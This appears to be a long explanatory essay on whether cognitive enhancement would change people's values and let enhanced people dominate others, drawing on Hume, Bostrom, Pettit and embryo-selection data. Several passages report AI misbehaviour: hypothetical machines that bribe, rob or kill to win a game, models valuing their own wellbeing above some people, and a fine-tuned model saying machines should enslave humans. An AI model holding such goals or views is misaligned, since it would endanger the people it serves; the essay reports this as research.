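# Would greater intelligence change a mind's priorities, and would enhanced minds dominate unenhanced ones?

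## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's mental ability above what it would otherwise have been. Possible methods include selecting embryos by their genes, editing embryos' genes, drugs, and brain implants. Two questions recur in the debate over whether people should do this. One is whether a mind made much more intelligent would come to care about different things. The other is whether greatly enhanced people would rule, exploit or harm everyone else.

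Whether greater intelligence would change a mind's priorities and whether enhanced minds would dominate others are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. A woman whose intelligence rises far above anyone else's might lose interest in money, her career and most of her friends' conversation because she only wants to work on the mathematics of knots. Her values would have changed a great deal, but she would be no danger to anyone. Ten thousand enhanced people might instead want a good house, some respect and, above all, a good start for their own children, as most people do. They could win the school places, then the jobs, then the public offices, and within two generations write the rules that everyone else lives under. Their values would still be quite ordinary, as were those of many slaveholders, who loved their families and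 went to church.

The two questions are logically independent, but the answer to one affects the likely answer to the other. A person who stopped caring about status would have less reason to seek power, while a person who stopped caring about other people would have fewer scruples about using it.

### The fear as a chain of four steps

The fear of a superior population turning on the rest, which Francis Fukuyama and George Annas did much to spread, runs through four steps.

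1. Some intervention makes a group of people far more intelligent. Genetics and medicine bear on this, through trials and measured effects.
2. Their priorities move away from those of everyone else. The evidence is partly philosophical, about whether intelligence constrains values at all, and partly psychological, from studies that compare the values of people with higher and lower test scores.
3. Their intellect brings them power over others. This is a matter for economics and history, and it depends heavily on who gets access and how many they are.
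4. They use the power to mistreat the unenhanced. Experiments and historical records on how power affects its holders are relevant, and so is the moral argument over whether superior minds would be entitled to special treatment.

A story in which each step leads smoothly to the next feels more probable than it is. If each of the four steps had an even chance, given the steps before it, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The risk of mistreatment would be higher, because mistreatment doesn't require a change of priorities. The ten thousand ambitious parents never went through one. With the same even odds on the other three steps, the risk would be 12.5 per cent. These odds are invented, but the calculation shows that much of the fear would remain even if the claim about values were refuted.

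Whether greater intelligence leads to power depends more on how widely the enhancing technology is distributed than on IQ. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a blog post by tsvibt defending human intelligence amplification ("HIA"), argues that if only a few people have an empowering technology, a minority with deviant morals might capture it and escape society's rules, or the few who have it might start to deviate. It adds that wide access would strengthen the majority that enforces the rules. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the majority would take up the technology, and at roughly the same time.

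### Intelligence, values and priorities

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve problems that are limited by thinking. Working out which of two phone contracts will cost less is such a problem, but carrying a sofa upstairs is not. tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 2* uses a broad definition of this kind, which includes good judgement, political charisma, creativity and empathy as well as mathematics and engineering, but excludes kindness, agreeableness, determination and conscientiousness.

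Empathy in this sense is skill at reading other people, which is different from kindness. A successful fraudster has plenty of it. The definition of greater intelligence therefore doesn't include greater kindness, and whether more intelligent minds tend to be kinder is an empirical question.

In studies of people, and in any realistic enhancement programme, the broad notion of intelligence narrows to what IQ-type tests measure, because nobody can reliably raise a trait they cannot measure. In the essay, tsvibt takes seriously the worry that a programme aimed at IQ might produce people who are more capable but no wiser, and compares them to a three-year-old who wakes up with an adult's strength but still has a toddler's self-control.

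IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread in a population) of 15 points. About one person in 44 scores 130 or more.

A final value is something a mind cares about for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it cares about as a means to something else. A mother who takes a dull night job to pay for her daughter's schooling places instrumental value on the job and final value on her daughter's welfare. If she won the lottery, she would quit the job. Her priorities, meaning the order in which she pursues her ends, would change, but she would still care about her daughter's welfare for its own sake.

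Much of the confusion about enhanced minds comes from failing to distinguish final goals, which a mind pursues for their own sake, from the means it uses to reach them. A far more intelligent person would see better ways to reach the same ends and would drop many of their former pursuits. To their friends, this could look like a change in their final goals. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns only final goals, so it is compatible with large changes in behaviour.

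### Domination and oppression

The verbs "rule", "exploit" and "harm" cover very different situations, which political philosophers' concept of domination helps to distinguish. Domination is having unchecked power to interfere in another person's life, whether or not anyone uses it. A lodger without a lease, whose landlady could evict her tonight for any reason or none, lives under domination even if the landlady treats her well.

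The philosopher Philip Pettit set out this account in *Republicanism* (1997). His central case is a slave with a kindly master, who never beats him, never gives him an unwelcome order, and lets him come and go as he likes. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly not free, though he would be if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. The slave can do as he likes only because his master permits it, and that permission could end if the master fell into a bad mood, went into debt or died. A prudent slave therefore watches his master's face, flatters him, and keeps certain opinions to himself.

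Pettit defines domination as follows: one party dominates another when it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. "Arbitrarily" means roughly that nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests. A tax collector interferes with taxpayers but does not dominate them if they can contest the bill in court and vote out the government that set it.

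Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference, have replied that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Almost anyone could knock down a stranger in the street, but it would be odd to call the stranger unfree for that reason. If the master really is certain never to interfere, they see little to complain of. Pettit answers that a person whose safety rests on someone else's goodwill has a different standing from a person whose safety rests on law. Both sides have a point about enhanced people. The probability of harm matters a great deal to the people who might suffer it, but a promise that enhanced people would be nice does not settle the matter, because even a kind master's slave depends on the master's goodwill.

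Oppression is the unjust use of such power against a group over time. For example, landlords in a town oppress families of one religion if, for decades, they charge them more for worse flats and evict those who complain. Oppression requires domination or something close to it, but domination can last for generations without becoming oppression.

Enhanced people could come to dominate others without wanting to, because the usual checks stopped working on them. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists several ways this might happen. Ordinary people would be worse at understanding what enhanced people were doing, worse at noticing when they were mistaken or lying, and less able to punish them. An early group of enhanced people might also form a close community whose members failed to catch one another's errors. The essay offers these as possibilities to investigate, and its writer does not believe all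 of them.

### What enhancement can do in late 2026

Enhancement is hard to define. It is commonly contrasted with therapy, which repairs something that has gone wrong, but Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, give six reasons to distrust this contrast. Vaccination fits either label. A brain disease might lower a gifted person's ability by one standard deviation and still leave her above average, so curing her, which is plainly therapy, would make her a genius. Someone who starts two standard deviations below average and gains one has been enhanced but remains below most people who have not. It is also unclear how far inside the body an intervention has to be, since spectacles and a good secretary also extend what a person can do. Defining enhancement as any intervention that raises ability above what it would otherwise have been removes the need to distinguish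 it from therapy, but doesn't settle whether such external aids count.

Embryo selection is the method already on sale. A cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) yields several embryos. A company reads each embryo's DNA and combines the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score, and the parents choose which one to implant. The process does not alter any genes. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points, with wide uncertainty for any particular child.

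The claims have since grown. In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics advertised a model worth 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch of ten. Without the test, parents would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the gain is half as large, about 7 points. With five embryos it is about 5 points. "IQ" here refers to a short verbal and numerical reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Among siblings, the model's score accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences in underlying ability, after correcting for the test's unreliability.

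A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that this kind of screening is unproven and that clinics should not yet use it.

Even so, a gain of 7 points is not absurd, though it is near the ceiling. The expected gain is the spread of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, multiplied by how far the best of *n* random draws tends to lie above the average, which is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Both of the company's figures imply a spread of roughly 4.6 points, so they are at least consistent with each other. Nucleus says its score captures about 62 per cent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. The gain rises with the square root of that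 share, so a score that captured all of the variance would give about 9 points from ten embryos. Gwern's *Embryo selection* reached the same ceiling by another route some years ago. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the industry, puts the upper limit at 6.

Real families would gain less than this because some eggs fail, some embryos are abnormal or fail to implant, and the top-ranked embryo is often not the one that becomes a child. When Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients, using the scores available in 2016, a theoretical gain of about 3 points from ten embryos fell to between 0.4 and 0.7.

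Embryo editing could in principle do much more, because it would not be limited to gene variants the parents carry, but it is still at the laboratory stage. The older CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA. When Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tried it on human embryos, it mostly failed, deleting large pieces of chromosomes and sometimes whole ones, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). In June 2026 the team reported better results with base editing, which rewrites single DNA letters, on a cholesterol gene and two haemoglobin genes. In some embryos it changed every copy of the cholesterol gene. But the Czech site Centrum.cz, in *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu*, also describes unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, embryos whose cells carried different edits, and rare chromosome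 damage.

NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) notes that making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States. Dozens of other countries also forbid it. At least two American start-ups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are working on the technique anyway. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that Origin's founder, Cathy Tie, wants to use it against inherited disease and rules out using it to raise intelligence. Raising intelligence this way is hardly feasible at present, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects and a large gain would need many edits at once. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo screening, told SynBioBeta in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that this may be "quite a few years away".

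Drugs and implants have done still less to raise intelligence. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate give some healthy people small, temporary gains on particular tests of attention or memory. Implants restore lost function, as when surgeons use electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and obsessive-compulsive disorder, or when other devices let paralysed people move a cursor by thought. Nobody appears to have shown that any drug or implant raises general intelligence in healthy people.

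This is far from what writers on strong amplification have in mind. *HIA and X-risk part 2* asks readers to imagine gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius or a genius one of the most intelligent people in the world. On Nucleus's figures, a couple who wanted 30 points from one round of selection would need about ten billion embryos, or about three million with a perfect genetic score. Enthusiasts therefore hope to grow eggs from other cells and repeat selection or editing over several rounds in the laboratory. One commenter on the essay thinks this might be technically possible within five to ten years, given several hundred million dollars. Another expects even 20 or 30 points to take about fifty years, but calls that a wild guess.

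A gain of 30 IQ points is large for the person who has it but need not produce a new kind of being. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement moderate if the result lies within or just beyond the present human range, and radical if it lies far beyond, as Brennan (2023) explains in *Weak transhumanism*. An average person who gained 50 points would reach 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 already has. That enhancement would be moderate, and studies of living people are directly relevant to it. Someone who went from 150 to 200 would be beyond any scale that psychologists can calibrate, and we have only argument and analogy for reasoning about such a mind.

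## Does high intelligence force a mind towards particular values?

Arguments about minds far more intelligent than humans draw on an older dispute over whether reasoning can change what a person wants. Plato and the Stoics taught that reason should govern the passions. Many people still assume something similar, that anyone who thought clearly enough would come to want better things. If they are right, a large gain in intelligence would improve people's values almost automatically.

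### What reasoning can do to a desire

David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In his view, desire always provides the motive, and reasoning only directs it. Arithmetic and other reasoning about relations between ideas do not motivate by themselves. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Reasoning about causes and effects helps people find out how to get things, but someone who is indifferent to an effect will be indifferent to its cause as well.

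Hume inferred that reason cannot restrain a desire either, because only an opposing impulse could do that. On his view, when a man seems to master his anger by reason, another passion has restrained it. This is why Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Reasoning can still end a desire that depends on a mistake. Hume's example is a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. If he is convinced that it doesn't, the longing stops. He also stops wanting to do something as a means to an end when he learns that it doesn't work. But Hume thought that reason could neither justify nor condemn a desire that rests on no false belief, if the person has chosen effective means to satisfy it. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, or to accept his own total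 ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

He also explained why people believe otherwise. Some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are calm and produce little feeling, so people mistake them for reason. On Hume's account, a judge who coolly turns down a bribe is acting on a settled desire to be fair, though she may think she is following her intellect, and an equally clever colleague without that desire would take the money.

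### Any goal is possible, but is any goal likely?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended this kind of thinking to all possible minds. His orthogonality thesis reads: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that a mind could pursue almost any final goal, however intelligent or stupid it was. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve goals. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

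Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind would lack the memory to hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can motivate people without any desire. A very intelligent agent might still have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might never acquire them. It might also be so alien that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires. To refute the thesis, a critic would have to rule out all three possibilities, which is much harder than finding a fault in Hume's theory.

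The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute partly because it is a weak claim. Any level of intelligence could be compatible with any goal even if some combinations were far more common than others. Similarly, a man 190 centimetres tall can weigh 60 kilograms or 160, yet tall men are heavier on average than short ones. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to what is logically possible and adds that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

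Many readers have taken the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, which is a stronger claim than that nearly any pairing of the two is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates these claims. When its author asked readers in an informal poll what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility, so the polls mainly show that the name is confusing.

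The post also lists ways intelligence and values could be correlated. For example, it might be very hard to predict people's behavior without some real social feeling. If so, most minds that were good at understanding people would also care about them to some degree. Knowing which minds are logically possible wouldn't settle whether this is true. Bostrom makes a separate claim about likelihood, that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim is about engineering and has no bearing on what happens when a human becomes more intelligent.

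### Would a rational mind discover what is right and do it?

The main philosophical rival to Hume's view is that we can learn something about ends by reasoning. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) read Kant as holding that greater rationality brings both better insight into what is moral and a stronger motive to do it.

Derek Parfit argued against Hume by imagining a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He knows that when Tuesday comes he will suffer like anyone else. He has made no mistake about the facts, so on Hume's view his preference is not contrary to reason. Parfit thought him plainly irrational. If Parfit is right, some final preferences are unreasonable in themselves, and a fully rational mind would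 not have them.

Peter Singer gave a more historical version in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he compared reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. He argued that early humans had to justify their conduct to others in their own group. Once they gave reasons that were meant to hold for everybody, it became hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within their tribe, or only to their species.

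To conclude from such views that very intelligent minds would behave well, one needs three premises, which Häggström (2021) sets out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The first, moral realism, is that objective moral truths exist. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find them, which he calls moral cognitivism, though most philosophers use that term for the view that moral statements express beliefs. The third, which he calls moral internalism, is that any such agent that finds them will act on them. He doubts that all three hold, and calls the combination a "tall order".

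Moral realism has more support among philosophers than outsiders tend to expect. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards it, and 28 per cent rejected or leaned against it. Its defenders say that the wrongness of torturing a child for fun is as certain as almost anything people believe. Opponents answer that evolution would have given social animals strong feelings about such acts whether or not there were any moral facts.

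Even if there are moral truths, they might not favour human beings, so a mind that reliably did what was right could still be dangerous to us. Häggström recalls a case that Bostrom discusses, in which pleasure is the only good. A superintelligence that knew this would have a moral reason to replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for human extinction, though they don't endorse it.

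Greater intelligence should help a mind discover moral truths if they can be worked out like theorems. But a highly intelligent mind could still miss them if recognizing them takes something else, such as the ability to feel that another person's pain matters. Bostrom replies to Parfit that the man with the odd attitude to Tuesdays could be a superb planner, and therefore highly intelligent in the relevant sense, even if he is not fully rational.

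The history of moral philosophy gives limited support to the hope that more intelligent minds would agree about morality. Kant and Hume were both extraordinarily intelligent, and they disagreed about the foundations of ethics. Moral philosophers rarely settle a disagreement by finding the mistake, as mathematicians usually do when they disagree about a proof. Parfit replied that people have studied ethics without religion for only a short time, so it is too early to expect agreement. That is a fair reason to keep looking, but it gives little reason to expect a gain of 50 IQ points to produce agreement.

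The link between knowledge and action looks weakest. In the same survey, 35 per cent leaned towards internalism about moral motivation and 30 per cent against it, with the rest taking neither side. Everyday counterexamples seem common. A surgeon may become convinced that she ought to give away half her income, yet go on giving a tenth. Internalists can say that she is slightly moved, or that she doesn't sincerely believe it. The first answer isn't enough for the argument, which works only if moral knowledge outweighs her other desires. The second makes moral knowledge harder to acquire. If only people who are moved count as knowing, a mind that cared for nobody might never acquire that knowledge, however well it reasoned.

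The rationalist case could be true, but only if each of its premises holds in a strong form. Its strongest part is the claim that moral truths exist, but their existence would not by itself change anyone's motives.

### Can a mind that thinks about everything avoid thinking about its goals?

Müller and Cannon raise an objection that doesn't start from moral truth. They think the argument that superintelligent machines threaten humanity depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good means to a given goal. General intelligence is the human kind, which includes stepping back to ask what the problem is. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because he sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. A chess program with only instrumental intelligence would keep playing for checkmate.

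They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they argue that a machine would need to look beyond its task to threaten everyone. They imagine a program for the board game Go that realises it could win by bribing its opponent, and could get the money by robbing a bank. If it can think of that, they ask, why would it stop before wondering whether some things matter more than winning at Go? They conclude that a machine with the broad intelligence needed to be so dangerous could also reconsider its goals.

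Häggström agrees that a highly intelligent machine could reconsider its goals, but argues that it would have to judge them by the goal it already holds, because it has no other standard. A machine built to make paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by working out which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal. It might switch for the sake of paperclips if a stronger machine threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if it complied.

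He treats moral thoughts the same way. The Go program can correctly conclude that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments or reduce the amount of pleasure in the world, but neither conclusion motivates it. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, the program will reject as false the claim that killing everyone would be bad, much as an intelligent person rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

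The reply shows that a mind can be broadly intelligent and still hold a fixed goal without contradicting itself. It does not show that such minds are actually stable. Häggström also admits that the reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a settled final goal of this kind. That assumption would be false if moral truths had the power his opponents claim for them.

Müller and Cannon's description of reflection fits human beings better. Few people judge all their goals by a single one. A man can judge his ambition by how it affects his marriage, then judge his devotion to his family by whether it harms his neighbours. Because he can use one value to examine another, reflection can change his priorities, and perhaps his final values, without relying on moral truths outside him. Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion, since people don't know clearly what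 they want and try out goals until something suits them. On either account, an enhanced person would have more to reconsider than a paperclip machine.

### One resting point, several or many

Häggström, developing a suggestion by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, compares these positions by picturing all possible goals as a landscape and a mind's goals as a point that may move across it as the mind reflects and learns. On the orthogonality thesis, the point can come to rest almost anywhere. If all three of the rationalist's premises hold, every path ends at the goals that morality prescribes. There may also be several resting points, or none, in which case the goals keep changing for ever.

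If there are several resting points, where a mind ends up depends on where it starts, just as rain falling a few metres apart on either side of a ridge reaches different seas. Two people who began with slightly different mixtures of sympathy and pride might both reflect carefully for a hundred years and end up with very different values. Nobody knows how many resting points human values have, but philosophers who argue for one extreme or the other give too little attention to this middle case.

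Minds could also converge for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider machines that can rewrite their own goals and let others inspect them. Suppose such a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. The machine would have served its original goal better by visibly changing itself to care about keeping its word.

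Among many evenly matched machines, this pressure could lead each one to keep giving up a little of its original goal to become easier to trust or harder to blackmail, until nearly all of them had almost the same goals. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any environment, from a weak one, that almost any pairing can exist in some environment. Their examples count against only the strong thesis, because a machine far more powerful than everything around it would have no need to change its goal.

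On this argument, a mind's goals depend on the balance of power as well as on its intelligence. People cannot rewrite their motives or open them to inspection in this way, so the pressure on them would be weaker. That pressure would also favour goals that win trust or help a mind survive among rivals, and these need not include kindness to those with nothing to offer.

### Intelligence that comes with values already in it

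The arguments so far treat intelligence and values as separate parts that could in principle be combined in any way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) denies that real minds work like this. An animal can't learn to avoid poisonous berries if the first one kills it, so evolution gave animals a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit the berry out in time. Heylighen thinks that perception and learning developed around thousands of such built-in preferences, so that what an animal notices and remembers depends on what it needs.

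Heylighen also argues on computational grounds that no agent can examine every possible action and then pick the best. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. An agent therefore needs some prior sense of what is relevant. This is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem. In Heylighen's view, values supply that sense of relevance, and a mind that ignored everything except one supreme goal would be lost among the options.

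If Heylighen's argument were entirely right, it would count against the possibility of a highly intelligent, single-minded agent as well as its likelihood. But his calculation only rules out exhaustive search. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because it learned which positions look promising. Those judgements are values in Heylighen's broad sense of systematic preferences, but they all serve the single end of winning. A mind may need many instrumental values to act effectively in the world, but these don't determine its final values. Heylighen could fairly answer that chess is a tiny closed world and that skills learned there don't carry over to open ones. That makes single-minded superintelligence look harder to build, and so less likely, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

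His evolutionary argument is also about what is likely. It gives good reason to expect that an evolved mind will care about some of the things evolution selected for, but these include rank and the success of one's own offspring as well as affection.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, offer a rough test, because researchers can compare less capable models with more capable ones. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then worked out what scale of values would best explain the choices. More capable models chose more consistently, and their scales were more alike. This may be because the models learn from much the same text and their makers train them in similar ways, rather than because more capable models discover moral truths. Some of the shared values were also unattractive. Some models valued human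 lives differently by nationality, and some put their own wellbeing above that of certain people. The measurements are also open to doubt, because a forced choice produces an answer even where a model has no real preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that small changes in how they presented a question could greatly alter the values that models expressed.

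Heylighen cites more recent work, including a study from 2026, as evidence that models improve at moral reasoning as they improve at reasoning in general. But answering moral dilemmas well is a skill, and a fraudster may have it too. Heylighen also claims that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because it has absorbed human values along with human knowledge. That may hold for a model with ordinary training, but the model's values are a product of that training, and Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a modest amount of further training can change them. They trained a capable model on several thousand examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it sometimes replied to unrelated questions by saying that machines should enslave humans.

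### The enhanced human's starting point

Most of this debate concerns machines, whose designers might give them almost any goal, whereas an enhanced human starts with human values. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem as different as two people could be, have very similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds. He also thinks that a digital copy of a human brain might keep some of its human motives even after being enhanced to superintelligence, although the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. A child whose parents selected her as an embryo grows an ordinary human brain without any copying, so the concern about arbitrary goals such as counting sand or making paperclips does not apply to her.

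High intelligence is compatible with some very bad human values. Hermann Göring scored 138 on an IQ test in prison at Nuremberg. His case shows that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that enhanced people would treat the unenhanced well, though a single case can't establish how common such people are or whether more intelligent people behave better on average.

Hume's fruit example suggests that enhancement should do most to correct values that depend on mistakes about the world, and much less to change those that don't. Take a man who hates the people of the next village because he believes their grandparents poisoned his family's well. If he became much more intelligent, he might look into the story and find that the well had gone bad on its own. His hatred would fade if it rested on the story, but if he liked the story because he already hated them, he would use his greater intelligence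 to find a better one.

The result of reflecting on conflicting values is harder to predict. A mother who cares about her own children and also about strangers could follow Singer's escalator and conclude that she has been giving her children too much, or she could use the same intelligence to construct an excellent defence of putting them first. Her conclusion will probably depend on how much she cared about strangers to begin with and who she spends time with while thinking it over.

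## How could enhancement change what a person cares about?

An enhanced person would start with human values, but she might not keep all of them. She could reject some after thinking them through, or pick up new ones from new friends. The enhancement itself could also change her temperament without her noticing.

### Learning more and thinking harder

Better knowledge often changes a person's priorities without changing their final values. Suppose a retired teacher gives £50 a month to a dogs' home because she can't bear animals to suffer. Then she works out how many hens the same money could get out of cages, and gives it to a campaign against battery farming instead. She still cares about animal suffering, but has found a cheaper way to reduce it.

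Knowledge can change feelings as well as plans. The blogger Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) gives the example of a needle that has just been in the arm of someone with HIV. Anyone who understands infection would recoil from it, even though the virus is invisible. Similarly, a person with an intuitive grasp of exponential growth could be frightened by the first thousand cases of a new disease well before their neighbours were.

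New understanding can also undermine the concept on which a person's value depends. Suppose a man's chief aim is to keep his family's noble blood pure, and he then learns genetics. Ten generations back, his family tree has 1,024 places. He probably carries no DNA from many of the people who filled them, and no gene made any of them noble. He wanted pure blood for its own sake, so he can't just choose a better means to some further goal. He might conclude that he had really cared about loyalty to his relatives, or about feeling superior to other families, but he can't work out which from the old aim alone. Peter de Blanc, writing in 2011 about artificial agents, called this an ontological crisis.

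Philosophical arguments might do the same to more central values. An evolutionary debunking argument runs roughly as follows: people believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers because ancestors who believed it left more descendants, and they would believe it whether or not it was true, so the belief deserves little trust. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that such arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values. They discuss artificial systems that might be persuaded, but people can be too. Philosophers who accept these arguments still seem to favour their own children, and nobody knows whether a much more intelligent person would be more likely to act on the arguments. According to tsvibt, the fact that values depend on understanding counts in favour of enhancement, because better values may need insights nobody has had yet.

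Reflection can also remove inconsistencies. Imagine a woman with three job offers. She prefers the hospital to the school because it pays more, the school to the charity because the hours are shorter, and the charity to the hospital because its work matters more to her. These preferences form a circle, which she can break by reversing any one of them, and each reversal puts a different job at the top. Intelligence would help her notice the circle, but consistency alone doesn't determine which preference she should reverse.

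An enhanced person's values might not change much faster than anyone else's. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, value change may depend less on clever ideas than on the time people need to find conflicts between the values they profess and the values they act on, and then to change their conduct.

### New abilities and new company

Enhancement could change what a person cares about without any argument, by changing what they enjoy and who they spend time with. Suppose a man has played in the same pub quiz team every Thursday for ten years. After a large gain in intelligence, he knows nearly all the answers and gets bored, because much of the fun was in not knowing. He starts spending Thursdays with people who design proteins. Five years later he shares their ambitions, and he may also think less of people who go to pub quizzes.

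For children, company probably matters more. tsvibt suspects that very able children with too few peers become drawn to ambitious projects that they can do alone and without anyone's permission. With enough peers, they might prefer to work with others. He also thinks that bullying, stifling schools and adults who don't follow their own rules leave some clever children with little faith in society. He calls much of this speculative, and says the share of clever children harmed in this way by their upbringing could be 4 per cent or 40 per cent.

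In *Downside risks of genomic selection*, tsvibt suggests that governments, ideological movements or parents might also try to recruit enhanced children for a cause, and that parents who had selected a child for certain traits might seem to value her for those traits rather than for herself. Persecution could make enhanced people selfish or nihilistic. tsvibt also considers whether people are kind only while they depend on one another. If so, someone who no longer needed ordinary people might become cruel to them. These changes depend on how others treat enhanced people or how much they need one another, so two groups with the same gain in IQ could turn out very differently.

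### Side effects on temperament

Medical treatments sometimes change what people want. Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists to help people with Parkinson's disease move, and some of these patients begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), a study of 3,090 patients by Weintraub and colleagues, found a disorder of this kind in 17 per cent of those taking the drugs and 7 per cent of the others.

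Algernon's law, as described in tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, gives a general reason to expect some drawback from raising intelligence. If evolution could have made human brains more intelligent in some way and did not, the change probably didn't help people leave more descendants. The drawback might have been a worse temper, but it could equally have been a need for more food, which hardly matters in a rich country.

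With genetic methods, it is possible to estimate the side effects. Many variants affect more than one trait, and geneticists describe the overlap between two traits by their genetic correlation, *r*_g, which runs from −1 to 1. If selection or editing changes trait X by ΔX, the expected change in trait Y is:

ΔY = *r*_g × (*h*_Y / *h*_X) × ΔX

Both changes are in SDs, and *h* is the square root of heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from their genes. Dividing ΔX by *h*_X converts the gain in X into units of genetic spread. Multiplying by *r*_g then gives the genetic change in Y that goes with it, and multiplying by *h*_Y converts this back into a change in the trait itself.

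Suppose selection raises intelligence by 2 SDs, or 30 IQ points, that intelligence has a genetic correlation of 0.25 with some other trait, and that the two traits are equally heritable. The other trait would then rise by ΔY = 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5 SD, enough to move an average person to the 69th percentile. The effect is larger at the extremes. If the other trait were ruthlessness, the share of people more than 2 SDs above the present average would nearly triple, from 2.3 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

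A published figure gives a milder result. In *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture*, the genetic correlation between general cognitive ability and negative affect, the tendency to have unpleasant emotions, is −0.19, with a standard error of 0.04. For heritability from common variants alone, *GWAS meta-analysis reveals novel loci and genetic correlates for general cognitive function* gives 21.5 per cent for cognitive function, and *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites about 18 per cent for the main personality traits. If negative affect resembles those traits, *h*_Y / *h*_X is about 0.91, and a 2 SD gain in intelligence would lower negative affect by about 0.35 SD. The standard error alone means the fall could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 SD. With broader estimates of heritability, about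 40 per cent for personality and tsvibt's figure of over 70 per cent for IQ, the fall would be about 0.29 SD. For positive affect, the genetic correlation is −0.06, too small to tell apart from zero.

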